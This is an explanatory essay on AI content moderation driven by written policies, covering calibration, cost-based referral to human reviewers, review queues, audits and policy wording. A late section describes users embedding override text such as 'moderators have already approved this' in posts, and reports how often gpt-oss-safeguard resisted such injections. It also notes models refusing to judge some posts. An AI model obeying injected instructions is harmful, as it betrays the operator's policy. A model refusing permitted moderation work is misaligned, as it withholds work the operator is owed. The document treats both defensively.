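The layout of a language model's instructions can affect its output much as a random seed does. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which bullet points, capital letters or spacing changed how well models performed. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes how differently structured prompts can produce similar average accuracy on multiple-choice questions but different answers to individual questions. An operator that compares only average accuracy would miss these differences.

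Current models seem steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found that 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers varied how much of the policy it received. When two models differed, two of the researchers often couldn't agree on which decision was better, so some of those differences weren't simple errors.

Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's hate-speech verdict, although larger models were more robust. Such a reversal is sometimes correct if the policy lets members of a group reclaim a slur, because the speaker's identity is then relevant. If the policy makes no such exception, the reversal is an error and possibly discriminatory.

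Different companies' systems can disagree far more than retrained copies of one model. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. The systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 to 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.417 to 0.943 for hateful sentences about "woke people". The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so each model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The disagreement is therefore closer to a gap in policy than to instability, and a written definition might have removed much of it. The scores also aren't fully comparable, because some measure a system's confidence and others rate severity.

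Disagreement between models can reveal conflicts between rules, as well as questions that the policy team never decided. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for how its models should behave. All five broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often in cases where their responses differed most, and many of these failures exposed direct conflicts between principles. Three models that judged whether responses complied with the rules agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the wording differently. An operator that compares models would still need someone to read the posts and determine whether its rules conflict or are just unclear.

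A model's stated confidence is a weaker guide. A model is calibrated if, over many posts, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that calibrated models can still disagree about an individual case, and that researchers haven't settled how such disagreements relate to estimates of uncertainty. One calibrated model might rate the statue post 80% likely to break the rules and another 30%, and an operator who saw only one of those figures wouldn't know that the models disagreed.

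### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from natural variation that no further knowledge would remove. The standard example is the result of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of our models, tools or understanding, so better information can reduce it. If nobody knows whether a coin is fair, that uncertainty is epistemic, and tossing the coin a thousand times would remove most of the doubt.

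*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that reports a reason for its uncertainty. The paper calls missing evidence aleatoric and policy gaps epistemic. Cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while policy gaps prompt changes to the policy or the model. Sending the two kinds to different places is sensible, but "aleatoric" is an odd name for missing context, since it usually means uncertainty that more information can't reduce. Reading the comment above the statue post could remove the doubt entirely.

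The label makes some sense if the system can never see the thread. If 60 of 100 identical statue posts are meant to praise the killing and 40 to ask for more statues of women, a model that sees only the picture and caption can't be right about more than 60, however many examples it trains on. The variation is effectively random to the model. That limit disappears once the system can read the threads, so the uncertainty was aleatoric only relative to what the operator chose to show the model. Chen and Zhang mention a similar criticism of the whole distinction, which is that uncertainty people consider irreducible may have a cause they haven't discovered.

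An operator that treats the doubt as irreducible may also send the post without its thread to a senior reviewer and ask for a best guess. A junior reviewer who can open the thread would do better, because experience is of little use without that context.

The term "epistemic" suits an unstable model reasonably well, because more or better training data might show which of several equally accurate versions to trust, but it suits a policy gap less well. Until the forum's policy team decides whether its rule covers historical assassins, the model has no correct answer to learn. Another thousand reviewers' verdicts on the statue would show how reviewers guess, but the team would still have to decide.

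## When the system should refer a case

Reviewing the statue post takes somebody's time, while deciding it automatically risks a mistake. Let q be the probability that the moderation system's verdict is wrong, C the cost of a wrong verdict and R the cost of a review. If the system acts alone, the operator can expect to lose q × C. If a reviewer who is always right takes the case, the operator loses only R. Referral is therefore worthwhile when

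q × C > R

which is the same as q > R / C. If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $10, the system should refer any case where the chance of error is above 5%. A verdict with an 8% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $0.80, so a review saves money. At 2% the expected cost is $0.20, and the system should act alone.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability h, a review only reduces the chance of error from q to h, and the condition becomes (q − h) × C > R. If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 9%.

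A verdict is wrong here if the policy team would not have given it. When a case exposes a policy gap, one answer from the team can settle many posts. Suppose a wrong verdict on the statue post costs $0.20, the system has an even chance of being wrong, and a policy meeting costs $200. Holding the meeting for one post would save an expected $0.10. But if the forum expects 5,000 similar posts, the expected loss is $500, which is more than the meeting costs. An evidence gap, such as a missing comment thread, usually affects only one post.

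### Unequal harms

A single value of C is too simple if wrongful removals and missed violations do different amounts of harm. As before, let p be the probability of a violation, M the cost of missing one and W the cost of a wrongful removal. A review is worthwhile only if it costs less than both leaving the post up, p × M, and removing it, (1 − p) × W. The system should therefore refer posts within a band:

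R / M < p < 1 − R / W

On a platform where a wrongful removal costs $4, a missed violation $1 and a review $0.40, the system should refer posts whose probability of violating the policy is between 0.4 and 0.9. If a second platform has the costs of the two mistakes reversed, the range is 0.1 to 0.6. A post with a probability of 0.8 goes to a reviewer on the first platform and is removed automatically on the second. A system that refers the posts closest to 0.5 would choose badly on both.

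At these prices, the band disappears once a review costs more than $0.80, and no case is worth referring. If both mistakes cost the same, the limit is half the cost of a mistake, because a calibrated system that picks the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

### Overconfident models

These rules depend on the real probability of error, but the operator has only an estimate. Suppose a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $10, as before, and a model reports 97% confidence in each of 10,000 verdicts but gets only 85% of them right. An operator that trusts the reported confidence expects 300 mistakes, costing $3,000. Reviewing every verdict would cost $5,000, so the operator reviews none. The 1,500 actual mistakes then cost $15,000. An underconfident model wastes money by sending reviewers cases that it would have decided correctly.

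Overconfidence seems to be common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six fairly small general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven collections of harmful and harmless text, and all six were overconfident. Hu used expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Among the five models in the main ranking, the average gap ranged from 12.7 to 36.8 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B had the largest.

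A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each verdict by a number that the operator fits on labelled examples. If that number is 3, a confidence of 95% becomes about 73%, and 99% becomes about 82%. In Hu's tests, this reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction changes no verdicts and leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. It therefore helps an operator that derives its threshold from costs, but makes no difference to one that reviews the 1,000 least confident cases each day.

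Good calibration doesn't make a model a good moderator. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, even though it had the lowest calibration error of the five models.

Calibration can also fail when a model moves from a test set to a real platform. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and about 52% of Llama's flags were right. If only 1% of posts were harmful, about 1% of its flags would be right at the same error rates. An operator should therefore fit any correction on a sample of its own posts.

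### Predicting the model's errors

Instead of relying on one measure of confidence, Bachar and colleagues train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model receives the content and a definition of the category, such as hate speech. It must answer with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition".
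2. Software collects signals about the answer. These include the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest answers, the confidence it reports on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether it chose either of the inconclusive answers.
3. An error predictor, which is a simple linear model trained on cases with known answers, turns the signals into a probability that the verdict is correct.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, the software refers the case. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised cost on a separate set of cases.

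Restricting the answer to a single number makes its probability easy to read. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.05, the margin of 0.85 suggests a fairly safe verdict. With 0.48 and 0.45, the margin is only 0.03.

The inconclusive answers, which correspond to evidence gaps and policy gaps, made up less than 5% of the data, but removing them from the error predictor increased costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. For most models, removing the answer probabilities increased costs the most. Removing the self-reported confidence increased costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

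Bachar and colleagues tested the system on 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had published with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They also tested it on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content. They used nine language models, including gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several open Qwen and Llama models, all of which are well behind current models.

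On the texts, the error predictor used with gpt-4o-mini ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a correct one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best single signal. Referrals fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900 cases. They also fell for five of the other six models in this test, but rose from 84 to 205 for Qwen3-14B.

On video, referrals for gpt-4o-mini fell from 107 to 80 out of about 300, but the error predictor brought little or no benefit for the Llama and Qwen models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, even the reported cost was higher than the cost of never referring anything. Each model's test set contained only 45 errors, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

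Bachar and colleagues also asked the models to write three steps of reasoning before answering. This made the models more confident and worsened their calibration, so the researchers left it out of their reported results. The models may have become more confident because a model that has just written an argument for an answer will assign that answer a high probability, whether or not the argument is good.

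That finding may not apply to models trained to reason. Hu tested a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had a calibration error of 0.109 and flagged 17% of harmless items, compared with 0.368 and 85% for the ordinary version. The extra training may explain more of this improvement than the written reasoning does. But some reasoning models provide less information to error predictors. OpenAI hides the answer probabilities of gpt-5.4-mini, for example, so an operator using it would lose the most useful signals.

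### Recalculating the savings

For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the error predictor. The best single signal cost $132, and never referring anything cost $127. The saving looks too large, because the formula appears to credit each caught error twice:

cost = C × missed errors + (R − C) × caught errors + R × correct verdicts referred

A caught error should cost R, the cost of the review, but the formula gives it a cost of R − C. This counts the saving twice, because a caught error already avoids the C that the formula adds for each missed error. The paper describes the result as a cost relative to never referring. Subtracting C would make sense on that basis, but missed errors should then cost nothing, because an operator that never refers cases misses them too.

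The paper doesn't publish a corrected total, but its figures are sufficient to estimate one. There were 150 errors in the test set, so a cost of $127 for never referring implies about $0.847 per error. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or $0.542. For their formula to give $38, the system must have caught about 100 errors and missed 50:

- Published formula: 50 × $0.847 + 148 × $0.542 − 100 × $0.847 ≈ $38
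- Plain sum: 50 × $0.847 + 148 × $0.542 ≈ $123

By simple addition, referral saved about $4, not $89. The paper's F1 scores suggest the system caught slightly more errors, about 105, which would lower the total to $118.

The error predictor was still much better than the best single signal, which would cost $207 to $219 on the same basis. But for the other six models tested on the texts, the plain sum comes to between $128 and $164, so never referring would have been cheaper. A threshold chosen with the plain sum might have done better. A referral is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 32% under the published formula, but only above 64% under the plain sum, so the system probably referred too many cases.

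The savings are small mainly because reviews were expensive compared with errors. About 68% of the gpt-4o-mini verdicts that the system referred were wrong, just above the 64% needed to break even. Reversing those verdicts would have cost about $83, less than reviewing them, although inconclusive verdicts can't be reversed. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the plain sum would be about $55, compared with $127 for never referring. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the business a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave. An operator that also counted harm to users would probably set that cost much higher, which would make referral more valuable.

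The researchers also examined other ratios of review cost to error cost. For gpt-4o-mini, they list relative costs of 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9. The same cases are referred each time, so more expensive reviews can only increase the cost, and the fall to 38 can't be right. The 38 matches the dollar total reported elsewhere in the paper and is probably in a different unit from the other two figures.

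### Learning to defer

An error predictor estimates whether the model is wrong but not whether a person would do better. A method called learning to defer takes both into account. In the original version, engineers train a classifier and its referral rule together. The training penalises the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, people's mistakes on the cases it refers, and each referral itself. The classifier can then concentrate on cases it handles better than people do. In other versions, engineers leave the classifier unchanged and train only the referral rule, which is more practical for an operator that rents a language model from another company.

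If a model correctly decides 60% of sarcastic posts and 80% of Urdu posts, while reviewers correctly decide 62% and 98%, a confidence threshold would refer the sarcastic posts first and gain two correct decisions per hundred reviews. Learning to defer would refer the Urdu posts first and gain 18. But learning to defer requires engineers to know how accurate reviewers are on each kind of case, which can change when staff leave or the policy changes.

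Some versions also limit how much work people receive. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, a press release about a medical system, describes a method that lets organisations set workload limits during training. A fixed limit helps organisations plan staff numbers, but it can't adjust to a sudden surge in difficult posts.

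### When reviewers are busy

In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million for each of its roughly 15,000 reviewers. A reviewer who judged 500 posts a day for 20 days a month would review 10,000, so the whole workforce could review about 0.25% of posts.

Each referral also makes other cases wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where software immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to add it to a review queue. A wrong verdict does harm until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post.

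In the simplest example, one post arrives each period, and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. People view each post for 100 periods. If the software refers everything, the queue keeps growing. After about 100 periods, a new post has to wait about 100 periods for review, so from then on reviews come too late to matter. Referring nothing isn't much better, because the reviewer has nothing to do when they could have corrected half of the posts.

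Lykouris and Weng propose referring a post when

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

where r is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view it, and β controls how readily the system refers. With four types of post that each last 400 periods, the recommended β is 1/40. A post with an expected loss of 0.5 per period then goes to review if no more than five similar posts are waiting. If its expected loss is 0.1, it goes only if no more than one is waiting.

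Some posts that aren't borderline have a higher expected loss than posts that are. Suppose one type of post is equally likely to do 0.2 units of harm or 0.2 units of good. It is as borderline as possible, but leaving it up has an expected loss of only 0.1. Another type does 1 unit of good 95% of the time and 10 units of harm the other 5%. The software should leave these posts up because they do more good than harm on average, but the expected loss is 0.5, so they are a much better use of a reviewer's time.

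The researchers simulated a platform whose review capacity repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two. Their rule performed close to an idealised benchmark, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse, especially when posts attracted views for a long time. The simulation was simple: it had only two types of post, and its reviewers never made mistakes. According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta's earlier published systems chose posts for review much as a fixed threshold would.

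*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) extends the basic cost rule to a busy queue. Its system refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the price of a review plus the expected cost of the delay it causes. At the earlier prices of $0.50 for a review and $10 for an error, the system would refer any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right if the queue were empty and delay added no cost. If a backlog added $1.50 in delay costs, the threshold would fall to 80%. The system can therefore treat two identical posts differently because one arrived at a busier time, which users may reasonably find unfair.

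In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking account of the queue mattered only when experts couldn't keep up, but then it was essential. The tests didn't include content moderation, where the right answer is often less clear.

No threshold can make up for a severe shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system whose reliability changes over time and finds a point beyond which no referral policy can maintain safety standards without endless queues. For example, if a platform's standard requires 8,000 reviews a day and its staff can do 5,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a day. The operator then has to hire reviewers, improve the model or accept more mistakes. Otherwise, changing the threshold only determines which posts go unreviewed.

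### Confident mistakes and random audits

A model might be 99% confident that "we need more like her" is a request for more statues of women when the user is praising a killing. No practical confidence threshold would catch that mistake, because the operator would have to review nearly everything else as well. In the text test by Bachar and colleagues, the error predictor missed about 50 of gpt-4o-mini's 150 errors. The system accepted roughly 750 verdicts, including those 50, so about one in 15 was wrong.

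Specialised models can have the same problem. Hu found that models built for moderation were better calibrated than general-purpose ones and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their documentation covered.

Confident mistakes can also last a long time, because an operator normally learns the right answer only for cases that somebody reviews. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which 95% of videos and half of text posts are harmful. The text posts last longer and fill the queue, so reviewers never get to a video. The software then has no labelled videos to learn from and leaves every video up. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue that holds at most one post, reserved for types the software can't yet classify reliably, and reviewers always take that post first.

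Saketos and colleagues instead have their system estimate its accuracy separately for each level of confidence and use a cautious lower bound, which stays low until there is enough evidence to raise it. In a run of 50,000 cases, ten correct answers out of ten would give a lower bound of only 27%, and a hundred out of a hundred would give 88%. The system would need about 258 correct answers in a row to reach 95%.

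Both methods collect more reviews while the system is uncertain and fewer once it is confident. They also assume that the relationship between the system's signals and the right answer stays the same, but on a real platform it can change when users invent slang or the policy team revises the rules. A model that was reliable in March may be confidently wrong in June, when the system has stopped referring that kind of post for review.

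Random audits address this by sending some posts to reviewers regardless of the model's confidence. Suppose an operator audits 1,000 of the million verdicts its system makes confidently each day and finds 20 mistakes. That suggests about 20,000 mistakes a day, with an error rate probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. The audit corrects only 20 of them, but it reveals a problem that operators couldn't see from the confidence scores. Even if the audit found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 mistakes a day.

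A purely random sample finds few missed violations because they are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the system removed 250, including 90 wrongly, and left up 40 violations among the other 99,750. Auditing 100 removals would find about 36 mistakes, while auditing 1,000 of the posts left up would find 0.4 on average. The operator should therefore sample the two groups separately and take more posts from high-risk categories, widely viewed content and languages where it has little evidence. As long as it chooses randomly within each group and weights the results by group size, it can still estimate the overall error rate.

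The policy team needs to judge part of the sample itself, because frontline reviewers may misread a vague rule the same way the model does.

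## Preferences written as rules

The policy team can prevent some of these misreadings by writing clearer rules. Under policy-as-prompt, the team conveys its preferences to the moderation system mainly through the written policy, because the model receives the policy with every post.

### What goes in and what comes out

The policy and the instructions for answering usually go in the system message, which developers train models to prioritize over the rest of the input. The post goes in the lower-priority user message. If an operator checks a million posts a day against a policy of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the model processes 500 million tokens of policy a day, although software can save some of this work by storing the processed policy.

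OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, suggests several forms of answer. The shortest is a single digit, 0 or 1. Another adds the number of the rule the post broke, and the fullest also gives a confidence level and a brief rationale. Including the rule number adds little to the answer's length and helps the policy team see which clauses to check, for example when half of a forum's removals cite the same one.

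### Rewriting a policy for a model

A human reviewer who doesn't understand a rule can ask a colleague, but a model has only the text and whatever it learned in training. The text therefore has to include things that people would normally take for granted. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, warned that if a hate-speech policy doesn't specify which groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. They recommended defining each term once, splitting broad bans into narrow categories, and listing what a category excludes before what it includes.

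They also found that the order of categories matters, because a post that fits an early category may never reach a later one. They therefore generally put the most common category first, which often means starting with what users are allowed to post. They admitted that the resulting documents can be so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

OpenAI recommends that a policy for its newer models have four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. The policy should avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes priority in a conflict, and allow ambiguous cases to be sent to manual review. Early testing suggested an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens (about 300 to 450 words). Facebook's 2009 guidelines, at 15,000 words, are about 40 times that length, so an operator with guidelines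 that long would have to divide them into many small policies.

The forum's ban on "praise of violence" might become:

> Instruction: Decide whether the post breaks this policy. Check the A rules first. Answer with one rule number, or with FACTS or POLICY, and explain in one sentence.
>
> Definitions: "Violence" means deliberately killing or injuring a person, now or at any time in the past. It does not include fighting by soldiers in a war. "Praise" means presenting violence as admirable, or admiring a person because of it.
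>
> Allowed: A1, showing or discussing violence or violent people without praise. A2, admiring a violent person for something other than the violence. A3, quoting someone else's praise in order to criticise it.
>
> Not allowed: N1, praising violence. N2, calling for someone to commit violence. Both take priority over the rule that lets users celebrate national heroes.
>
> Examples: "She rid us of a tyrant. What a hero", under an assassin's portrait: N1. "She was 24 when they hanged her": A1. "Her poems deserve more readers": A2. "He calls her a hero. She shot an unarmed man": A3.
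>
> Unclear cases: Answer FACTS if the verdict depends on something you cannot see, such as the comment above. Answer POLICY if you have the facts but the rules do not settle the case.

### The statue post under the new rule

The new rule gives these answers:

| What the system knows | Answer |
|---|---|
| The user wants more statues of women | A1, allowed |
| The user admires the assassin for killing a tyrant | N1, not allowed |
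| The user wants someone to kill the prime minister | N2, not allowed |
| The system can't see the thread | FACTS |
| The user admires the assassin's courage | Open |
| The assassin belonged to a wartime resistance group | Open |

Courage is hard to classify here because the assassin showed it by killing someone, so A2 and N1 both seem to fit. The policy team could settle this by adding a sentence or example.

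Rewriting the definition of violence to cover the past creates the problem of the resistance fighter. The new definition also covers a statue of a general with the caption "we need more like him", which the team presumably wants to allow. The exception for soldiers allows the statue, but somebody then has to decide whether a resistance fighter who shot an occupying officer was a soldier. That question should come up much less often than the old one.

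The model should answer POLICY in both open cases, but it may pick a verdict instead. In tests by Bachar and colleagues, models that could choose an inconclusive answer did so less than 5% of the time.

An instruction for unclear cases can also hide a decision about which errors are worse. OpenAI's guide includes a sample spam policy under which the model lowers the severity by one level when a case is unclear. This favours leaving posts up, which suits an operator that considers wrongful removals worse than missed spam.

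Models can do some of the drafting. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for rules and organises them into a policy. In several domains, moderation models performed about as well with the sections it drafted as with expert-written ones. Such a system can find a workable definition of violence on the web, but the forum's own team has to decide whether users may admire assassins.

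### Difficulties in translation

Rewriting a policy can change moderation decisions even when the new version looks faithful to the original. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this on 2,115 playlist requests from users of a large music platform. GPT-4o-mini assigned each request to a category such as hate, self-harm or no violation, using the original policy or one of five rewrites. Accuracy was highest with a version that had bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version. A concise version and one with altered punctuation had nearly the same accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but the model classified some requests differently under each.

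Padding, not length alone, seems to explain the wordy version's poor result. When the researchers expanded the policy with more facts and examples, average accuracy rose, though some categories gained more than others.

Palla and colleagues treat their rewrites as nearly identical in meaning, but the samples they print differ slightly in what they cover. The original hate policy covers "praising, supporting, or calling for violence", while the concise version covers "endorsing or advocating" it. A user who admires a long-dead assassin is praising violence but may not be advocating any. Some of the changed verdicts could therefore be correct applications of a slightly different rule.

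Larger models were less sensitive to style, but even among the most capable models tested, two versions with almost the same overall accuracy differed by about five points on hate. *Case as Judge* (2026) still lists this sensitivity as an obstacle to consistent enforcement.

Majumdar and colleagues gave models the social network Bluesky's content labels with descriptions, either alone or with the reasons behind the policy, detailed labelling rules, or both. Across these versions, 95–96% of decisions stayed the same, so the extra text affected very few of them. This may be because most posts are easy to label, but a policy team that writes detailed rules should still check that they change the intended decisions.

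Policy-as-prompt also changes who makes policy. One careless label makes little difference among the thousands used to train a classifier, but a single altered sentence in a prompt applies to every post. An engineer who shortens "praising" to "endorsing" to save tokens has changed the forum's policy, perhaps without noticing. Policy staff need to know enough about models to test their wording. Palla and colleagues think operators may eventually employ "AI policy translators" to work between engineers and policy staff, and they suggest recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

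They also worry that operators will come to prefer whatever rules models handle well. A ban on a list of slurs is easier to automate than a rule with an exception for satire, so an operator may drop the exception even though the policy team still thinks satire should be allowed.

### Definitions and decisions

Adding a definition to the policy doesn't ensure that the model will apply it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. People from those groups had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding definitions or an exception to the prompt raised F1 for four systems and lowered it for two; the other two didn't allow additions. Even with the added text, only two systems beat the 59% accuracy of calling every post reclaimed.

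The definitions affected the explanations more consistently. Models repeated the supplied wording whichever verdict they gave, and "reclamatory", a word from the added text, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts. An operator therefore can't assume that an explanation quoting the policy shows how the model reached its decision.

Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks a policy. Adding an exception for reclaimed language lowered its average estimate by 0.13 for posts that used such language and by 0.06 for derogatory posts. Chance and Chang conclude that the exception made the system more lenient without helping it distinguish the two. The averages moved 0.07 further apart, so the exception may have helped slightly, but the system would probably also miss more real abuse. The forum's rule A2 could similarly lower the estimates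 for all posts about assassins, including those that praise the killing.

These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the comparison with people wasn't entirely fair. The labellers had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the models' instructions apparently didn't include that assumption. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from lacking information about the writer, which a better definition can't provide.

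### gpt-oss-safeguard

Developers can also train a model to follow whatever policy it receives. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two such models for anyone to download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models use an approach that the company first developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI taught that tool to reason from a policy to a verdict by having it label content under the policy and rewarding it for matching correct judgements by human experts.

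OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them:

- Safety Reasoner: 52.2%
- gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: 46.3%
- gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: 43.6%
- gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model: 43.2%
- gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training: 32.5%

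The training added nearly 14 points to the larger model's score. The scores also understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each text, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 93% of the time on each policy to score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need about 86%.

An operator can avoid some of these errors by checking one policy at a time, since accuracy drops slightly with each policy added to a check, according to the user guide. But ten separate checks cost more to run than one combined check, and the models are already expensive. OpenAI considers them hard to scale across all of a platform's content, and says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing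 power.

OpenAI saves money by using small, fast classifiers to select which content goes to Safety Reasoner. This sacrifices some of the flexibility, because the small classifiers don't take the policy as input. If the forum extended its violence rule to historical killings, a filter trained on present-day threats might never pass the statue post to Safety Reasoner, which would have the updated rule.

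OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, another reason to be careful with rationales.

### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply longer and more complicated policies. It uses 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

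- Level 0 policies have about 16 rules, which the model can check independently.
- Level 1 policies have about 29 rules, including exceptions that can waive another rule and conditions that can make one stricter.
- Level 2 policies have about 33 rules, written in terms of fictional concepts so that the model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

The scores below show how often three of the models, tested in mid-2026, produced exactly the right list:

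| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This scoring is severe, because one mistake among 29 rules makes the whole answer count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the models' lists differed from the correct ones. Their figures imply that GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 mistakes per case at Level 0, about one at Level 1 and two to three at Level 2. It therefore misjudged roughly 4% of rules at Levels 0 and 1, and 6% to 9% at Level 2. GPT-5.5's score seems to have fallen from 54% to 35% mainly because it had more rules to check, while the fictional concepts made it worse at judging each rule.

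gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had much more trouble with the exceptions and conditions. By the same calculation, its error rate rose from about 7% of rules at Level 0 to at least 11% at Level 1. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy that affected that rule, its Level 1 score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method requires about 29 checks per conversation instead of one. An operator could compromise by putting each rule and its exceptions in a separate short policy, much as the forum has done with violence.

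Some of the mistakes would matter on a forum. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a statement when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Despite rule A3, a model with this fault could remove a post that quotes praise for an assassin in order to condemn it. Models also applied exceptions too readily after finding one phrase that seemed to match.

*SafePyramid* has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained reviewer would produce a perfect list from 29 rules. Other language models wrote the conversations and policies and determined the correct answers, although experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. *SafePyramid* also uses chatbot conversations, which differ from posts on a platform.

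### The objection that a prompt guarantees nothing

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written policy can influence a model but can't guarantee what it does. They rely partly on a review of 287 papers by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), *Prompt Governance?*. Some of those papers report that stating priorities helps models resolve conflicts between instructions. Others report that models sometimes follow low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh warn of a "compliance illusion", in which the text satisfies everyone who reads it but the system behaves differently.

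The review is good evidence that written instructions can fail, but it doesn't show how often a content policy will fail. It sorts researchers' claims by type instead of measuring failure rates, and the papers it reviews date from 2022 to 2025 and cover many uses besides moderation.

The objection also concerns who controls the model. An operator's policy is usually one layer in a "prompt stack", with the model developer's instructions above it. Suppose the forum lets historians describe old killings in detail, but the developer has told the model to avoid graphic violence. The developer's instruction is supposed to take precedence, and the forum may never find out why its rule isn't working, because most developers keep their instructions secret. Models can also refuse to judge a post. GPT-5.5 did so in 7.9% of the *SafePyramid* cases, which the scores above leave out. An operator would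 have to send such posts to another model or a person.

This part of the objection is weaker when the operator itself runs a downloadable model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can write the system message, which OpenAI trained the model to prioritize over all other messages. No hidden instructions rank above it, although OpenAI's training still affects the model.

Users can also interfere by writing instructions into their posts, such as "moderators have already approved this". OpenAI tested a similar trick, using user messages to try to make the model say "access granted" against the system message. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. These were chat tests, so the rates may differ when the model is classifying posts, but an operator shouldn't assume that the model will always follow the policy over instructions in a post.

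### Testing against a reference set

An operator can test how the system behaves instead of trusting the written rules. The policy team labels a collection of posts, called a reference set, and engineers compare the system's verdicts with the team's. If they differ on 40 of 1,000 posts, the system's error rate on posts of that kind is probably between 3% and 5.5%. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that influences the verdicts, including the rules' wording, the model's training and any hidden instructions, even if the operator can't see them all.

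The critics accept much of this. *Prompt Governance?* calls for systematic tests with clear thresholds before release, and Neumann and colleagues want operators to check how changes in wording affect decisions. The forum could test several versions of the violence policy on its reference set, and the policy team could read the posts whose verdicts change.

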